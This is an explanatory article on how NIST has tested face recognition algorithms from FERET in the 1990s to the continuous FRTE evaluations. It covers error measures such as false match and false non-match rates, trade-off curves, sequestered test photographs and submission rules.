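# NIST's face recognition tests, the measurement methods they produced, and what they suggest for government testing of frontier AI models

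## How a face recognition algorithm is tested and what its errors are called

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to identify people. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies use it to check passports, and police forces use it to look for a suspect among millions of mugshots. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has tested this software since 2000, building on a Defense Department programme of the 1990s. Companies and a few universities submit algorithms to NIST, which runs them on photographs from government files and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. NIST called the tests the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023, when it split them into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers recognising who is in a photo, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation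 (FATE), which covers other judgements about a photo, such as the age of the person in it.

NIST's face recognition tests have a reputation for advancing the science of measurement as well as the software. That reputation matters more now that governments have begun to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day), because the face tests are a long record of how a government can measure commercial software it did not write.

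### From two photographs to a decision

A face recognition algorithm compares two photographs at a time. It finds the face in each one and passes it through a neural network, which the developer has trained on photographs labelled with people's identities. The network converts each face into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Engineers call the stored result a template. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that the network extracts identity information from faces in general, including those of people who were not in the training data.

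A second component, the comparator, takes two templates and produces a similarity score, a number that measures how alike the two faces are. The system counts a score at or above a threshold as a match and any lower score as a non-match. The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy, usually starting from a value that the vendor supplies. Most owners then use the same threshold for all users, cameras and lighting conditions.

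Scores have no standard scale, and they are not percentages or probabilities, though people often misread them that way. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of NIST training slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, lists algorithms whose scores run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 and from 30 to 70. In *Face Recognition*, a talk to computing researchers, Grother (2026) gave an example with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it at 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high on those algorithms. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the same pair a higher number than Paravision's, 0.562, but failed to match them, because about one in 500 pairs of different people would score as high on that algorithm. A score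 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores that the same algorithm gives to other pairs, which a test has to supply.

### Verification and the trade-off between its two errors

Verification, or one-to-one (1:1) comparison, answers the question of whether two photos show the same person. The person usually claims an identity first, by holding up a passport or picking up a phone. Two errors are possible. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly declares non-matches. For a threshold T:

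FMR(T) = different-person scores at or above T ÷ all different-person scores

FNMR(T) = same-person scores below T ÷ all same-person scores

To see how the two rates change, suppose a tester gives an algorithm twenty pairs of photos. The ten pairs that show the same person score 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.43. The ten pairs that show different people score 0.68, 0.61, 0.52, 0.45, 0.39, 0.33, 0.28, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.09.

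| Threshold | Same-person scores below it | FNMR | Different-person scores at or above it | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 1 in 10 (10%) | 0.68, 0.61, 0.52 | 3 in 10 (30%) |
| 0.70 | 0.66, 0.58, 0.43 | 3 in 10 (30%) | none | 0 in 10 (0%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 rejects the three different-person pairs that had passed, but it also rejects two more same-person pairs. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the two sets of scores overlap. To accept every same-person pair, the owner would have to lower the threshold to 0.43, which would also let through four of the ten different-person pairs. Testers plot one error rate against the other for every possible threshold to get an error trade-off curve. The owner picks a point on this curve by setting the threshold, without changing the software.

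This is why Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who runs the tests, told the government technology trade publication GCN in 2018 that a single percentage cannot express an algorithm's accuracy. In the example, the algorithm gets 16 of 20 pairs right at the lower threshold and 17 of 20 at the higher one. A bank that saw only "80%" and "85%" would not learn that strangers get in at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

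The zero in the table comes from only ten comparisons, so it does not show that errors never happen. Under the statistical "rule of three", if N independent trials produce no error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 divided by N, which is 30% for ten trials. To support a false match rate of one in a million, a tester needs at least three million error-free comparisons. NIST reaches such numbers by comparing each photo with many others. In one 2019 experiment, it compared 442,019 photos with 441,517 photos of other people, which gave 195 billion different-person scores for each algorithm. Those scores are not independent, because every photo recurs in hundreds of thousands of pairs, so Grother and colleagues caution that the lowest rate a test can support is somewhat higher than the rule gives.

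An algorithm sometimes produces no usable template from a photo. If testers left these photos out of the count, a developer could improve its error rates by building software that rejects every difficult picture. NIST gives any comparison that involves such a photo a score of zero, which raises the FNMR and lowers the FMR. In principle, a developer could exploit the lower FMR by having its software reject only different-person pairs, but the comparisons come in random order, so the software can't distinguish those pairs from same-person pairs.

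### Searching a gallery

Identification, or one-to-many (1:N) search, starts without a claimed name. An agency holds a gallery, which contains the templates of N enrolled people, and searches it with one photo, the probe. The algorithm returns a list of candidates, each with a score. Some of the people whom an agency searches for will be in the gallery and others will not, so a test has to include both kinds of search, and each kind has its own error:

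FPIR(N, T) = searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one candidate at or above T ÷ all such searches

FNIR(N, R, T) = searches for enrolled people whose own entry scores below T or ranks lower than R ÷ all such searches

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the false alarm rate, and the false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the miss rate. In the second formula, R is the number of candidates an examiner will look at. If the right person is sixtieth on the list and the examiner stops at fifty, the search has failed.

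Many police forces and vendors quote a hit rate, which is 100% minus the miss rate. NIST reports the miss rate because errors cause the problems. A doubling of misses from 1.5% to 3% looks trivial when it is reported as a drop in hits from 98.5% to 97%.

The N in both formulas matters because every person added to a gallery is another chance of a false match. If a search were a series of independent comparisons, an algorithm with an FMR of one in a million would produce about twelve false matches on every search of 12 million people. Developers can do better than this because a search algorithm can use the whole gallery to adjust its scores. Grother and colleagues found several algorithms whose FPIR hardly changed with gallery size. An FMR from a one-to-one test is a poor guide to how often a police search will produce false matches, and NIST measures FMR and FPIR separately.

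### Who bears each error

When a phone uses face recognition, a false non-match means the owner has to try again, while a false match lets somebody else unlock the phone. Manufacturers therefore choose a high threshold and accept some false non-matches. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID and warns, in a passage that Grother quotes, that false matches are more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

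Border control uses face recognition for several different tasks. At a passport gate, the software compares the traveller with the photo in the passport. A false non-match delays an honest traveller, and a false match lets an impostor into the country. At some airport boarding gates, the software searches a small gallery of the people booked on the flight. A miss there may mean that the traveller has to show photo identification, according to a report on facial recognition by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

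Compared with a passport gate, a visa fraud check reverses which party each error harms. The agency searches its files for applicants who have applied before under another name. A false positive can lead to an innocent person being accused, detained or deported, while a false negative helps the fraudster and harms the agency. A low false negative rate therefore protects the traveller at the passport gate but the state in the visa office. How often impostors appear also matters, because where they almost never try, the false non-match rate is the only one of the two error rates that anyone will notice.

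A police search can work in two ways. In "lights out" identification, as Grother calls it, the system applies a threshold and treats whatever passes as the answer. In an investigation, the threshold is zero and the algorithm returns a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores. Grother's slides show a search with eight candidates, whose scores range from 3.142 down to 0.016. An examiner on an investigation sees all eight. With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only the top candidate and excludes the second, which scored 2.998.

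In the investigative setting, a search for a person who is not in the gallery still returns, say, fifty faces, so the FPIR is 100% by construction for every algorithm. The only thing left to measure is whether an enrolled suspect appears high enough on the list. That measure does not cover searches for people who are not in the gallery, where every candidate is the wrong person. The only safeguard in those searches is the human examiner who reviews the list, whose performance NIST's algorithm tests do not cover.

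### NIST's role and its claim

NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. It cannot forbid the sale of a poor algorithm or require anyone to use a good one. Grother says the face tests are neither certification nor procurement, and NIST requires developers who advertise their results to add that these "do not constitute an endorsement". However, Chuck Romine told a committee of Congress in February 2020 that NIST was advising the US border agency on algorithms and thresholds, and that its biometric evaluations guide government purchases. Romine, who directed NIST's Information Technology Laboratory at the time, said this in his testimony, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*.

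Developers submit finished software, and NIST tests it as a black box, without access to its internal workings. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST first checks that the software gives the same outputs on NIST's computers as on the developer's, then times it, and only then runs the full test. NIST does not train the algorithms on its own photos, because customers mostly use such software as delivered. If the software tries to contact an outside server, NIST halts all of that developer's tests.

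Specialists call this technology testing. It runs every algorithm on the same stored photos, so it is cheap, large and repeatable. Scenario testing puts a few hundred volunteers in front of real cameras in a mock-up of, say, an airport gate, and operational testing measures a live system at work. Both show how people interact with the machines, which stored photos cannot, but a scenario test can never be repeated exactly, and in a live system nobody knows for certain which travellers were impostors. NIST's error rates describe the algorithm, so a buyer needs other sources to learn how the camera performs or how the queue moves.

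Romine also testified that NIST's evaluations advance measurement science by giving a scientific basis for "what to measure" and "how to measure". Romine had told another committee the same a month earlier, in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*. This is the agency's account of its own work. Brian Martin of Idemia, a company whose products NIST tests, made a different claim. He told GCN that face recognition would probably not be where it is without the tests, because they make everyone compete. He may well be right, but a contest can improve algorithms even with a crude measure, so that improvement doesn't show that the tests advanced measurement science.

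Five features would support the larger claim: a defined quantity, a repeatable procedure, stated uncertainty, comparability over time, and adoption by others. The quantity must be defined precisely enough that two laboratories with the same scores calculate the same number. FMR and FNMR at a given threshold meet that standard, but "accuracy" does not. A procedure is repeatable if the same software and photos give the same result on another day and another machine, which NIST's opening check tests. Stated uncertainty means that a published rate comes with an estimate of how far off it could be, such as the one the rule of three gives for an error that never occurred in the test.

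Comparing results over time is harder because both the algorithms and the photographs change. If the miss rate halves in four years, the cause may be better software or easier photographs, and a tester can separate the two effects only by running old and new algorithms on the same photographs.

NIST follows ISO/IEC 19795-1, an international standard for biometric testing that prescribes separate error measures for verification and identification. But Romine also said that NIST had contributed technically to many of the standards in that series, so NIST may partly be citing itself when it cites the standard. Use by people who had no hand in the drafting is better evidence that others adopted NIST's methods. Even that shows only that a method spread, because NIST could have borrowed it from another field.

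## 1993 to 2013: hidden test photographs and the first error trade-off curves

The US government began testing face recognition through the Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET), which the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office started in 1993. The programme paid for research on algorithms, a collection of photographs and a series of tests. The Army Research Laboratory, not NIST, designed, administered and scored the tests, and George Mason University collected the photographs. P. Jonathon Phillips worked on FERET at the Army laboratory before he moved to NIST, which also took over the photographs, so some methods that people now credit to NIST started as Army work.

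### Claims that nobody could compare

Researchers published many papers on face recognition in the early 1990s, and most reported excellent results. *The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues, 1998) reports that the typical paper claimed more than 95% correct recognition on fewer than 50 people. Few of the researchers had used the same photographs, and fewer still had followed a standard test that kept training and test photographs separate. A reader who saw 96% from one laboratory and 98% from another could not tell which algorithm was better, because the higher figure might come from a smaller group of people, pictures in which every face was in the same position, or an algorithm that had trained on the test pictures. Potential buyers had noticed the problem, and Phillips and colleagues wrote that users become sceptical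 when every researcher claims 99%.

FERET therefore needed some photographs that everyone could use and others that nobody had seen. Photographers held 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996. At each sitting they took 5 to 11 pictures of a person, two from the front with different expressions and most of the others from an angle. Some people came back months or years later, and the researchers called the later pictures duplicates. The collection grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people, in 1,564 sets.

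The programme released 503 of the sets to researchers and kept the rest hidden from developers. The released pictures resembled the hidden ones, so developers could train on suitable pictures but could not adjust an algorithm to the particular faces in the test. This was a real change of practice in face recognition. Sharing data was less novel, and Phillips and colleagues cited NIST's databases of handwritten characters as an earlier example. NIST had also tested speech recognition software on unseen recordings since the late 1980s.

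FERET's tests also mixed released and sequestered pictures, so part of each score came from faces a developer might have trained on. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took the March 1995 test, improved its algorithm and asked to retake the test in August 1996. It did much better, but by then the programme had released more pictures, and Phillips and colleagues warned against comparing the second result directly with the others.

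The testers also had to decide how hard the test should be. If it is too easy, all the algorithms score near the top and developers merely tune what they have, and if it is too hard, they all fail and nobody learns which problems the field has solved. Phillips and his co-authors called this the "three bears" problem, after Goldilocks, and made the photographs harder as the software improved. In the first test, in August 1994, algorithms searched for people in a gallery of 317. The second, in March 1995, used 831 people and raised the number of duplicates from 60 to 463.

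Scores still rose when both pictures came from the same sitting. The best fully automatic algorithm ranked the right person first in 78% of searches in 1994 and in 95% by March 1997, when the gallery held 1,196 people. Duplicates remained much harder. The University of Southern California's algorithm got 57% to 58% of them right in 1995 and about the same two years later. The lower figure was more relevant to the police, because a mugshot search nearly always compares pictures from different days.

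### One run, many experiments

The September 1996 test introduced a more original method. Developers ran their algorithms at their own sites, under a tester's supervision, and had three days to finish. Each algorithm received a target set of 3,323 pictures representing known people and a query set of 3,816 pictures to look up. It had to score the similarity of every query picture to every target picture, which comes to nearly 13 million scores. These scores form a similarity matrix, with a row for each query and a column for each target.

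In the 1994 test, each experiment had its own gallery and its own probes. A full matrix lets the tester choose both afterwards, without running the algorithm again. To test a gallery of 100 people, the tester picks 100 columns and the rows for other pictures of those people, then counts how often the best score among those columns is in the right person's column. To test a gallery of 200, the tester picks 200 columns and counts again. To measure the effect of a year's delay, the tester keeps only the rows whose pictures were taken at least a year after the gallery pictures. *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998) called these selections virtual galleries and virtual probe sets.

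The method works only if an algorithm follows three rules. It must score every pair, because a missing score spoils any experiment that needs it. It must finish its training before the test. Some algorithms of the time adjusted to the people in the gallery, and would have given different scores if the gallery had been smaller. The algorithm must also treat each picture as a different person. Both sets contained several pictures of many people, so the testers gave every picture a random name so that the names would not show which pictures were of the same person.

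One of the first uses of the matrix was to check how far the results depended on who was in the gallery. Phillips and colleagues built six galleries of about 200 people each, with nobody in more than one. The average score of the ten algorithms ranged across the galleries from 80% to 94% on same-sitting pictures, and from 24% to 69% on duplicates, which five of the galleries had. The delay between pictures does not explain the spread on duplicates, because it averaged about ten months in the gallery where the algorithms scored 24% and nearly eleven months in one where they scored 52%. The order of the algorithms also changed, and one from the University of Maryland came third on one gallery and ninth on three others. A laboratory with a single set of 50 faces could not check whether its ranking depended on the faces it had chosen.

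Testers could also use the same scores to measure performance on different tasks. Among the algorithms tested in March 1997, Southern California's did better overall at identification and Maryland's did better at verification, so a buyer could not use the result for one task to predict the other. The matrix with its virtual galleries has the best claim of anything in the FERET tests to be the face testers' own invention.

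### How to read an error trade-off curve

Most FERET results described searches for people who were in the gallery. The testers plotted the share of probes for which the right person appeared among the top 1, top 2, top 3 candidates and so on. Such a plot cannot show false alarms, because every probe shows someone in the gallery. For the 1994 test, the testers therefore added an experiment with a gallery of only 25 people and 305 probes, 204 of which showed people outside the gallery. The algorithm had to recognise the people in the gallery and reject the others, and the testers reported the result as a curve.

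The testers drew the curve by starting with a threshold above the highest score, so that nothing passed, and lowering it a little at a time. In the previous section's verification example, with its twenty pairs of photos, each pair that passes as the threshold falls changes one of the two error rates.

| Threshold | What has just passed | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.94 | Nothing | 0% | 100% |
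| 0.72 | The seventh same-person pair | 0% | 30% |
| 0.68 | The first different-person pair | 10% | 30% |
| 0.66 | The eighth same-person pair | 10% | 20% |
| 0.61 | The second different-person pair | 20% | 20% |
| 0.58 | The ninth same-person pair | 20% | 10% |
| 0.43 | The last same-person pair | 40% | 0% |

Each row gives one point on the curve, with FMR on the horizontal axis and FNMR on the vertical. With twenty pairs the curve is a staircase, but with millions the steps are too small to see. A better algorithm's curve is closer to the bottom left corner, where both errors are rare. The early face tests instead plotted the share of same-person pairs accepted, which is 100% minus the FNMR, on the vertical axis. This flips the curve upside down, so the best corner is the top left.

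At a threshold of 0.61, both error rates are 20%. Vendors often quoted this equal error rate as a summary, but few owners would choose that threshold, since most care much more about one error than the other.

A single point from each of two curves is not enough to compare two algorithms. In the 2002 test, the algorithm from the German company Cognitec accepted 90% of genuine claims at an FMR of 1% and 82% at an FMR of 0.1%. Two vendors advertising acceptance rates of 90% and 82% could therefore be describing the same software at different thresholds. Curves can also cross, so that one algorithm is better at a strict threshold and the other at a loose one.

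The logarithmic scale makes low error rates readable. On an ordinary 10-centimetre axis running from 0% to 100%, an FMR of 1% is one millimetre from the zero end and an FMR of 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from it, so nearly all the settings that a bank or a border agency would consider are too close together to tell apart. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold change the same width. If a 10-centimetre axis runs from 0.01% to 100%, each of the four tenfold steps takes up 2.5 centimetres.

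A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so the curve has to stop at the lowest rate the test can measure. In the 1994 experiment, a single false alarm among 204 probes was already 0.5%, and the testers used an ordinary axis. A logarithmic axis became useful when the tests grew to millions of comparisons. As algorithms improved, miss rates also fell, and NIST's later reports put both error rates on logarithmic scales. On an ordinary vertical axis, an algorithm that misses 1% would look almost the same as one that misses 0.1%, although the first makes ten times as many errors.

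### Where the curve came from

This curve predates the face tests, and its usual name, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC, comes from radio and radar. A radar operator's results depend on how well the equipment distinguishes an aircraft from noise and on how readily the operator reports one. In the 1940s and 1950s, the engineers and psychologists who developed signal detection theory wanted to separate these two effects. With the same equipment, a nervous operator reports more real aircraft and more false ones. The curve describes the equipment, and the operator's readiness to report determines the point on it. In face recognition, the algorithm corresponds to the equipment and the threshold to the operator's readiness to report.

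NIST's speech group worked on the closely related problem of deciding whether two recordings came from the same speaker. In 1997 Alvin Martin of NIST and his colleagues published a version of the curve that plots the two error rates against each other on scales stretched to give low rates more room. They named it the detection error trade-off (DET) curve, and NIST's face reports later used that name for their own plots of one error rate against the other.

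The face testers could not have taken the ROC from NIST's annual speaker tests, which began in 1996, because the first FERET curve came from the 1994 test. They must have taken it from the older theory or from other fields that already used it. The speech group's influence is easier to trace from 2000 onwards. The 2000 face test followed a method that Phillips had published with Martin and Mark Przybocki, who also wrote about the speaker tests. The face testers added a way to draw many such curves from one run, for different galleries and kinds of photograph, and later added enough photographs to measure the rare errors.

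### 2000: products for sale

By 2000, companies were selling face recognition systems, and government agencies kept asking the FERET sponsors which to buy. The counterdrug office responded with the first Face Recognition Vendor Test, FRVT 2000, and shared the cost with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Institute of Justice. NIST supplied software and some of the photographs. The test was also meant to teach vendors and customers that a performance figure is "virtually useless" to anyone who does not know the details of the test behind it (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2001, *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2000*).

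The sponsors tested algorithms and products separately. For the algorithm test, they gave each vendor 13,872 images and 72 hours to compare every image with every other, which made more than 192 million comparisons. For the product test, each vendor brought its own camera and lighting to a room at a Navy facility in Crane, Indiana. The room was set up like a doorway with access control. Three trained subjects walked towards the camera or stood in front of it, in time with a metronome to keep their movements the same for every vendor. The testers timed the system and noted whether it recognised the person. They also held up a photograph of one subject to see whether the system would accept it as the real person.

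The product test showed that performance depended heavily on the enrolment photograph, which is supplied in advance in an algorithm test. All five products did considerably better when they enrolled the subjects with their own cameras in the same room than when they used older pictures taken elsewhere. Three subjects were too few to produce meaningful error rates, and the sponsors described the test as a limited example of the more extensive testing a buyer should do.

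In 1998 the counterdrug office tested a face recognition product at the Crane facility for possible use at an access point in a federal building. The testers did not explain their method, and the vendor complained afterwards that they had used the wrong settings. That experience taught the sponsors to be careful with vendors, so in 2000 they published the test plan in advance and let vendors operate their own machines under supervision. Eight companies signed up, but one soon withdrew because its product was not ready. Another withdrew in protest at the method and sent its letter to all the other vendors. Two more left within 36 hours, but one of them came back the following week, so five companies took the test.

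Three of the five companies finished the comparisons in time. Banque-Tec got through about 9,000 images and Miros about 4,000, so their matrices were missing scores. The sponsors considered filling the gaps with the worst possible scores, or scoring each company on whatever it had completed. They rejected the first option because it would distort the results, and the second because a slow company might have gained accuracy by taking longer over each comparison. They published algorithm results only for the three companies that finished. Requiring a score for every pair makes comparisons fair, but it can leave a buyer without any figure for a product on sale.

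The sponsors also wanted to measure progress since FERET, which required testing on the old photographs. Some developers had worked with those photographs for years and would have had an advantage. Blackburn and colleagues therefore published each company's results on new photographs only. For the FERET photographs, they published just the best score at each rank, without naming the company that achieved it. This showed readers how far the field had advanced without letting any company advertise a result on familiar photographs. The researchers admitted that running the old algorithms on the new test would have been better, but they could not do so.

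### 2002: the border laws and the visa photographs

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which required NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies, and then the Enhanced Border Security and Visa Entry Reform Act of 2002. The government planned to use these technologies at border crossings. FRVT 2002 was part of NIST's response. Agencies that had only been curious about face recognition now expected to use it on millions of travellers, and tests on a gallery of 1,196 volunteers were not enough to predict how it would perform.

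The State Department supplied the photographs from its archive of Mexican applicants for non-immigrant visas. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) describes a main test on 121,589 images of 37,437 people. Each person had at least three pictures, which allowed the study of delays of up to about three years between photographs. It also protected against clerical errors, since an official would have had to make the same mistake three times to record one applicant as two people. Ten companies brought their systems to a naval base at Dahlgren, Virginia, in July and August 2002, and eight took the main test. Each of the eight had 264 hours to produce about 15 billion scores.

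Outputs of that size needed their own scoring software. The testers wrote standard file formats for the photographs, the raw scores and the results, and a package of scoring programs. Ross Micheals, Grother and Phillips described the system in *The NIST HumanID Evaluation Framework*, which Cover Pages (2003), a website about data formats, listed among the main references for the test. The formats were not specific to faces, and NIST soon used them for fingerprints too. FERET's matrix had become a general procedure for any technology that compares two samples and gives a score.

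On the visa photographs, Cognitec and Identix had the best verification results, with an FNMR of 10% at an FMR of 1%. In comparable experiments, errors had halved in two years. Sunlight was still a serious problem. In a smaller test with volunteers, the best system accepted 95% of genuine pairs when both pictures were taken indoors and 54% when one was taken outdoors, even if both were taken on the same day.

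#### Gallery size and elapsed time

With the visa archive, the testers could measure for the first time how search accuracy falls as the gallery grows. The best system put the right person first in 85% of searches when the gallery held 800 people, 83% when it held 1,600 and 73% when it held 37,437. Accuracy falls because each person added to the gallery might score higher than the right person, whose own score stays the same.

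Phillips and colleagues found that accuracy fell by two to three percentage points each time the gallery doubled, which would appear as a straight line on a graph with gallery size on a logarithmic scale. An agency planning a system could therefore estimate the loss from the number of doublings. Going from 800 to 37,437 people is about five and a half doublings, and accuracy fell by 12 points, or a little over two points per doubling. Extending the line to a gallery of 1.6 million people would put the best system of 2002 at roughly 60%, though the estimate is less certain beyond the range of the test.

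Accuracy also fell as the time between photographs grew. Phillips told the trade publication Route Fifty, in *Who is It?* (2002), that two years earlier the best systems had reached about 98% on pictures taken within minutes of each other and 65% on pictures taken 18 months apart. He added that developers did not know why. In 2002 the testers could sort the visa pictures into 60-day intervals, and they found that the top systems lost about five percentage points a year. Few of the pictures were more than three years apart, so the test could not establish whether the decline continued at that rate over the ten-year life of a passport.

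#### Watch lists

Border officers wanted to know whether a traveller was on a list of wanted people. In a watch-list search, unlike a mugshot search, nearly everyone photographed is not on the list, and the system must not raise an alarm for them. The testers counted a success only if the listed person ranked first and scored above a threshold. When that threshold allowed alarms for 1% of unlisted people, the best system identified 77% of the people on a list of 25 and 69% of those on a list of 300.

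A false alarm rate of 1% is high for a border. At that rate, an airport that screened 50,000 passengers a day who weren't on the watchlist would stop 500 of them. Raising the match threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the people who are on the watchlist.

The evaluation report, a longer companion volume by Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003), also titled *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, showed that the three kinds of task are versions of one. Any search has a rate of correct detections, a rate of false alarms and a number of candidates that somebody will look at. For a given gallery, an algorithm's performance is a surface in those three dimensions. If the watch list holds only one person, the task becomes verification. If the threshold is so low that every search raises an alarm, the task becomes a mugshot search, in which only the ranking counts. Until then,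 face testers had reported these tasks with different experiments and graphs. The common description helped define what a test measures, and the FPIR and FNIR in today's reports are rates of the same two errors.

NIST had already used its measurements to advise on the border systems. In November 2002, it recommended using two fingerprints and a face image together (NIST, 2002). About 2% of the fingers in the immigration service's database were too damaged to match, and the intelligence agencies had photographs but no fingerprints for many people on watch lists.

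#### Sex, age and the limits of the error estimates

FRVT 2002 was the first of these tests to compare accuracy between groups of people. The top systems' identification rates were six to nine percentage points higher for men than for women, though the gap shrank with age. The systems also did better with older people, identifying on average 62% of those aged 18 to 22 and 74% of those aged 38 to 42, and the rate kept rising by about five points per decade up to age 63.

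These figures describe missed identifications in searches where the person was always in the gallery, so they do not show which group had more false matches, the error that can lead to a wrongful accusation. All the photographs came from applicants for one kind of visa in one country, so the main results could not compare people of different origins. Grother's *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Supplemental Report* (2004) added results for an ethnic subpopulation and a standard way of reporting searches for people who may not be in the gallery. Phillips and colleagues wrote that the difference between the sexes was probably a general property of the software if other testers found it with other photographs. If they did not, it might come from the visa pictures or from a flaw in someone's method.

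Statements of uncertainty were the weakest part of the method. The report gave no confidence intervals, because biometric testers had not agreed on how to calculate them. Instead, the testers split the visa applicants into twelve separate galleries of 3,000 people and calculated both error rates for each, using the same threshold. They drew an ellipse around the twelve results to show how much performance might vary if an agency installed the same system, with the same setting, in twelve consulates. The ellipse did not show how close the measured average was to the true one. More galleries would locate the ellipse more precisely but would not make it smaller, because people differ from place to place.

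### 2006 to 2013: large gains and larger galleries

The next test, FRVT 2006, produced the most quoted result of the period. NIST reported that the best FNMR at an FMR of 0.1% had fallen from 20% in 2002 to 1% in 2006. Earlier figures in the same series were 79% for an algorithm from 1993 and 54% for the FERET algorithms of 1997. The 2002 figure is consistent with the earlier report, in which the two best systems had an FNMR of 18% at the same FMR.

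Both the software and the photographs had changed. The 1% came from high-resolution pictures taken under controlled lighting and from three-dimensional scans of faces, while the 20% came from ordinary visa photographs. Some of the gain was therefore due to better cameras. An agency that bought new software but kept its old photographs could not count on cutting its errors to one-twentieth. The combined figure was more relevant to an agency that could also replace its cameras. The series is good evidence that face recognition had improved enormously, but weaker evidence of how much of the improvement came from algorithms.

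In 2010 NIST included faces in a wider test, the Multiple Biometric Evaluation, and returned to police searches, using a gallery of 1.6 million people from mugshot files. The best algorithm put the right person first in 92% of searches. The straight line from 2002 would have predicted about 60% for a gallery of that size. The comparison is rough because mugshots and visa photographs differ, but that difference alone can't explain a gap of some 30 points. Developers now sent NIST their algorithms as compiled software, and NIST ran them on its own computers. This meant photographs from criminal records could stay in government hands, which could not be guaranteed when tests ran on vendors' laptops at a naval base.

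FRVT 2013 again used galleries of up to 1.6 million people. NIST also searched with poor webcam pictures that police took when booking suspects, and the algorithms missed far more people than they did with proper mugshots. NIST published the results in May 2014 and reported improvements of up to about 30% since 2010. Each of these tests was a separate event with its own deadline, so a developer that improved its software soon after the 2010 test had to wait about three years for NIST to measure it again.

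## Since 2017: testing every submitted algorithm continuously

In February 2017 NIST replaced its occasional verification test with one that accepts algorithms at any time, according to Neurotechnology, a company that competes in it. NIST made the same change to its search test in June 2019. Developers no longer had to wait three years for a new measurement. By that June, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) was in its sixteenth edition in two years. NIST reported that the previous edition added 49 algorithms from 42 developers, all received in early March.

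NIST had already run an open-ended test for fingerprint software, called Ongoing MINEX, since the 2000s. In face recognition, the format attracted far more entrants than any earlier test. Eight companies took the main test in 2002. By autumn 2026, more than 400 developers had entered more than 1,200 verification algorithms, according to a research dataset behind *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update.

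NIST said it split its tests into FRTE and FATE in 2023 to make their scope and goals clearer. It kept the same submission rules. Besides age estimation, FATE includes tests of software that grades the quality of a photo or detects a morph, which is a single image that blends two people's faces.

### From a signed form to a published error rate

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), the form for the search test, does not allow anonymous entry. Someone with the authority to commit the company signs the agreement and mails the paper original to NIST. The company can withdraw without a trace until NIST receives its software. After that, NIST publishes all the results under the company's name, so a company cannot take the test privately and announce only a good score. The software does not have to be on sale, so a buyer who likes a result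 has to check that the vendor will supply that version.

Acme then compiles its algorithm into a library, a file of machine code that other programs can call but people cannot easily read. It names the file libfrvt_11_acme_000.so, with 000 to be replaced by 001 in the next version, then encrypts it and sends it to NIST. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) specifies the functions that the library must contain. One loads the settings, another turns a photo into a template, and another compares two templates and returns a score. Acme chooses the template's format. NIST's program calls these functions in the same way for every entrant, so NIST can test a university's algorithm and a large vendor's without knowing how either works.

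After checking and timing the software, NIST uses it to make a template from each sequestered photo, stores the templates and runs the comparisons. If the software crashes or runs too slowly, NIST stops and asks for a new version. The 2023 interface allowed a median of 1.5 seconds per template and 0.1 milliseconds per comparison on one processor core. Until March 2021, the limit for a comparison was five milliseconds. The 195 billion comparisons in the 2019 experiment would take one core 31 years at the old limit and about seven and a half months at the newer one. NIST can shorten this by using many processors at once.

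NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm after it has the scores. Suppose it has ten million scores from pairs of different people and wants a false match rate of one in a million. It sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so that ten pairs pass. It then publishes the share of same-person scores that fall below that threshold as the FNMR. The method works whether an algorithm's scores run into the thousands or stay below 1. It also stops developers from lowering their FNMR by accepting more false matches.

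For searches, NIST fixes the false alarm rate. In the September 2026 results, the target false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.003, or three false alarms in every thousand searches for people outside the gallery, according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*. Acme's customers, however, have to choose a threshold in advance. The false match rate they get depends on their cameras and on the people in front of them, and it can vary widely with sex, age and country of birth.

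Finally, NIST regenerates the whole report, with Acme's results beside everyone else's. The main page lists the two newest algorithms from each developer. NIST archives the reports on older ones and does not normally run them on new photographs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) acknowledges that an older algorithm may outperform the ones on the main page. Acme must wait four calendar months before it can enter again.

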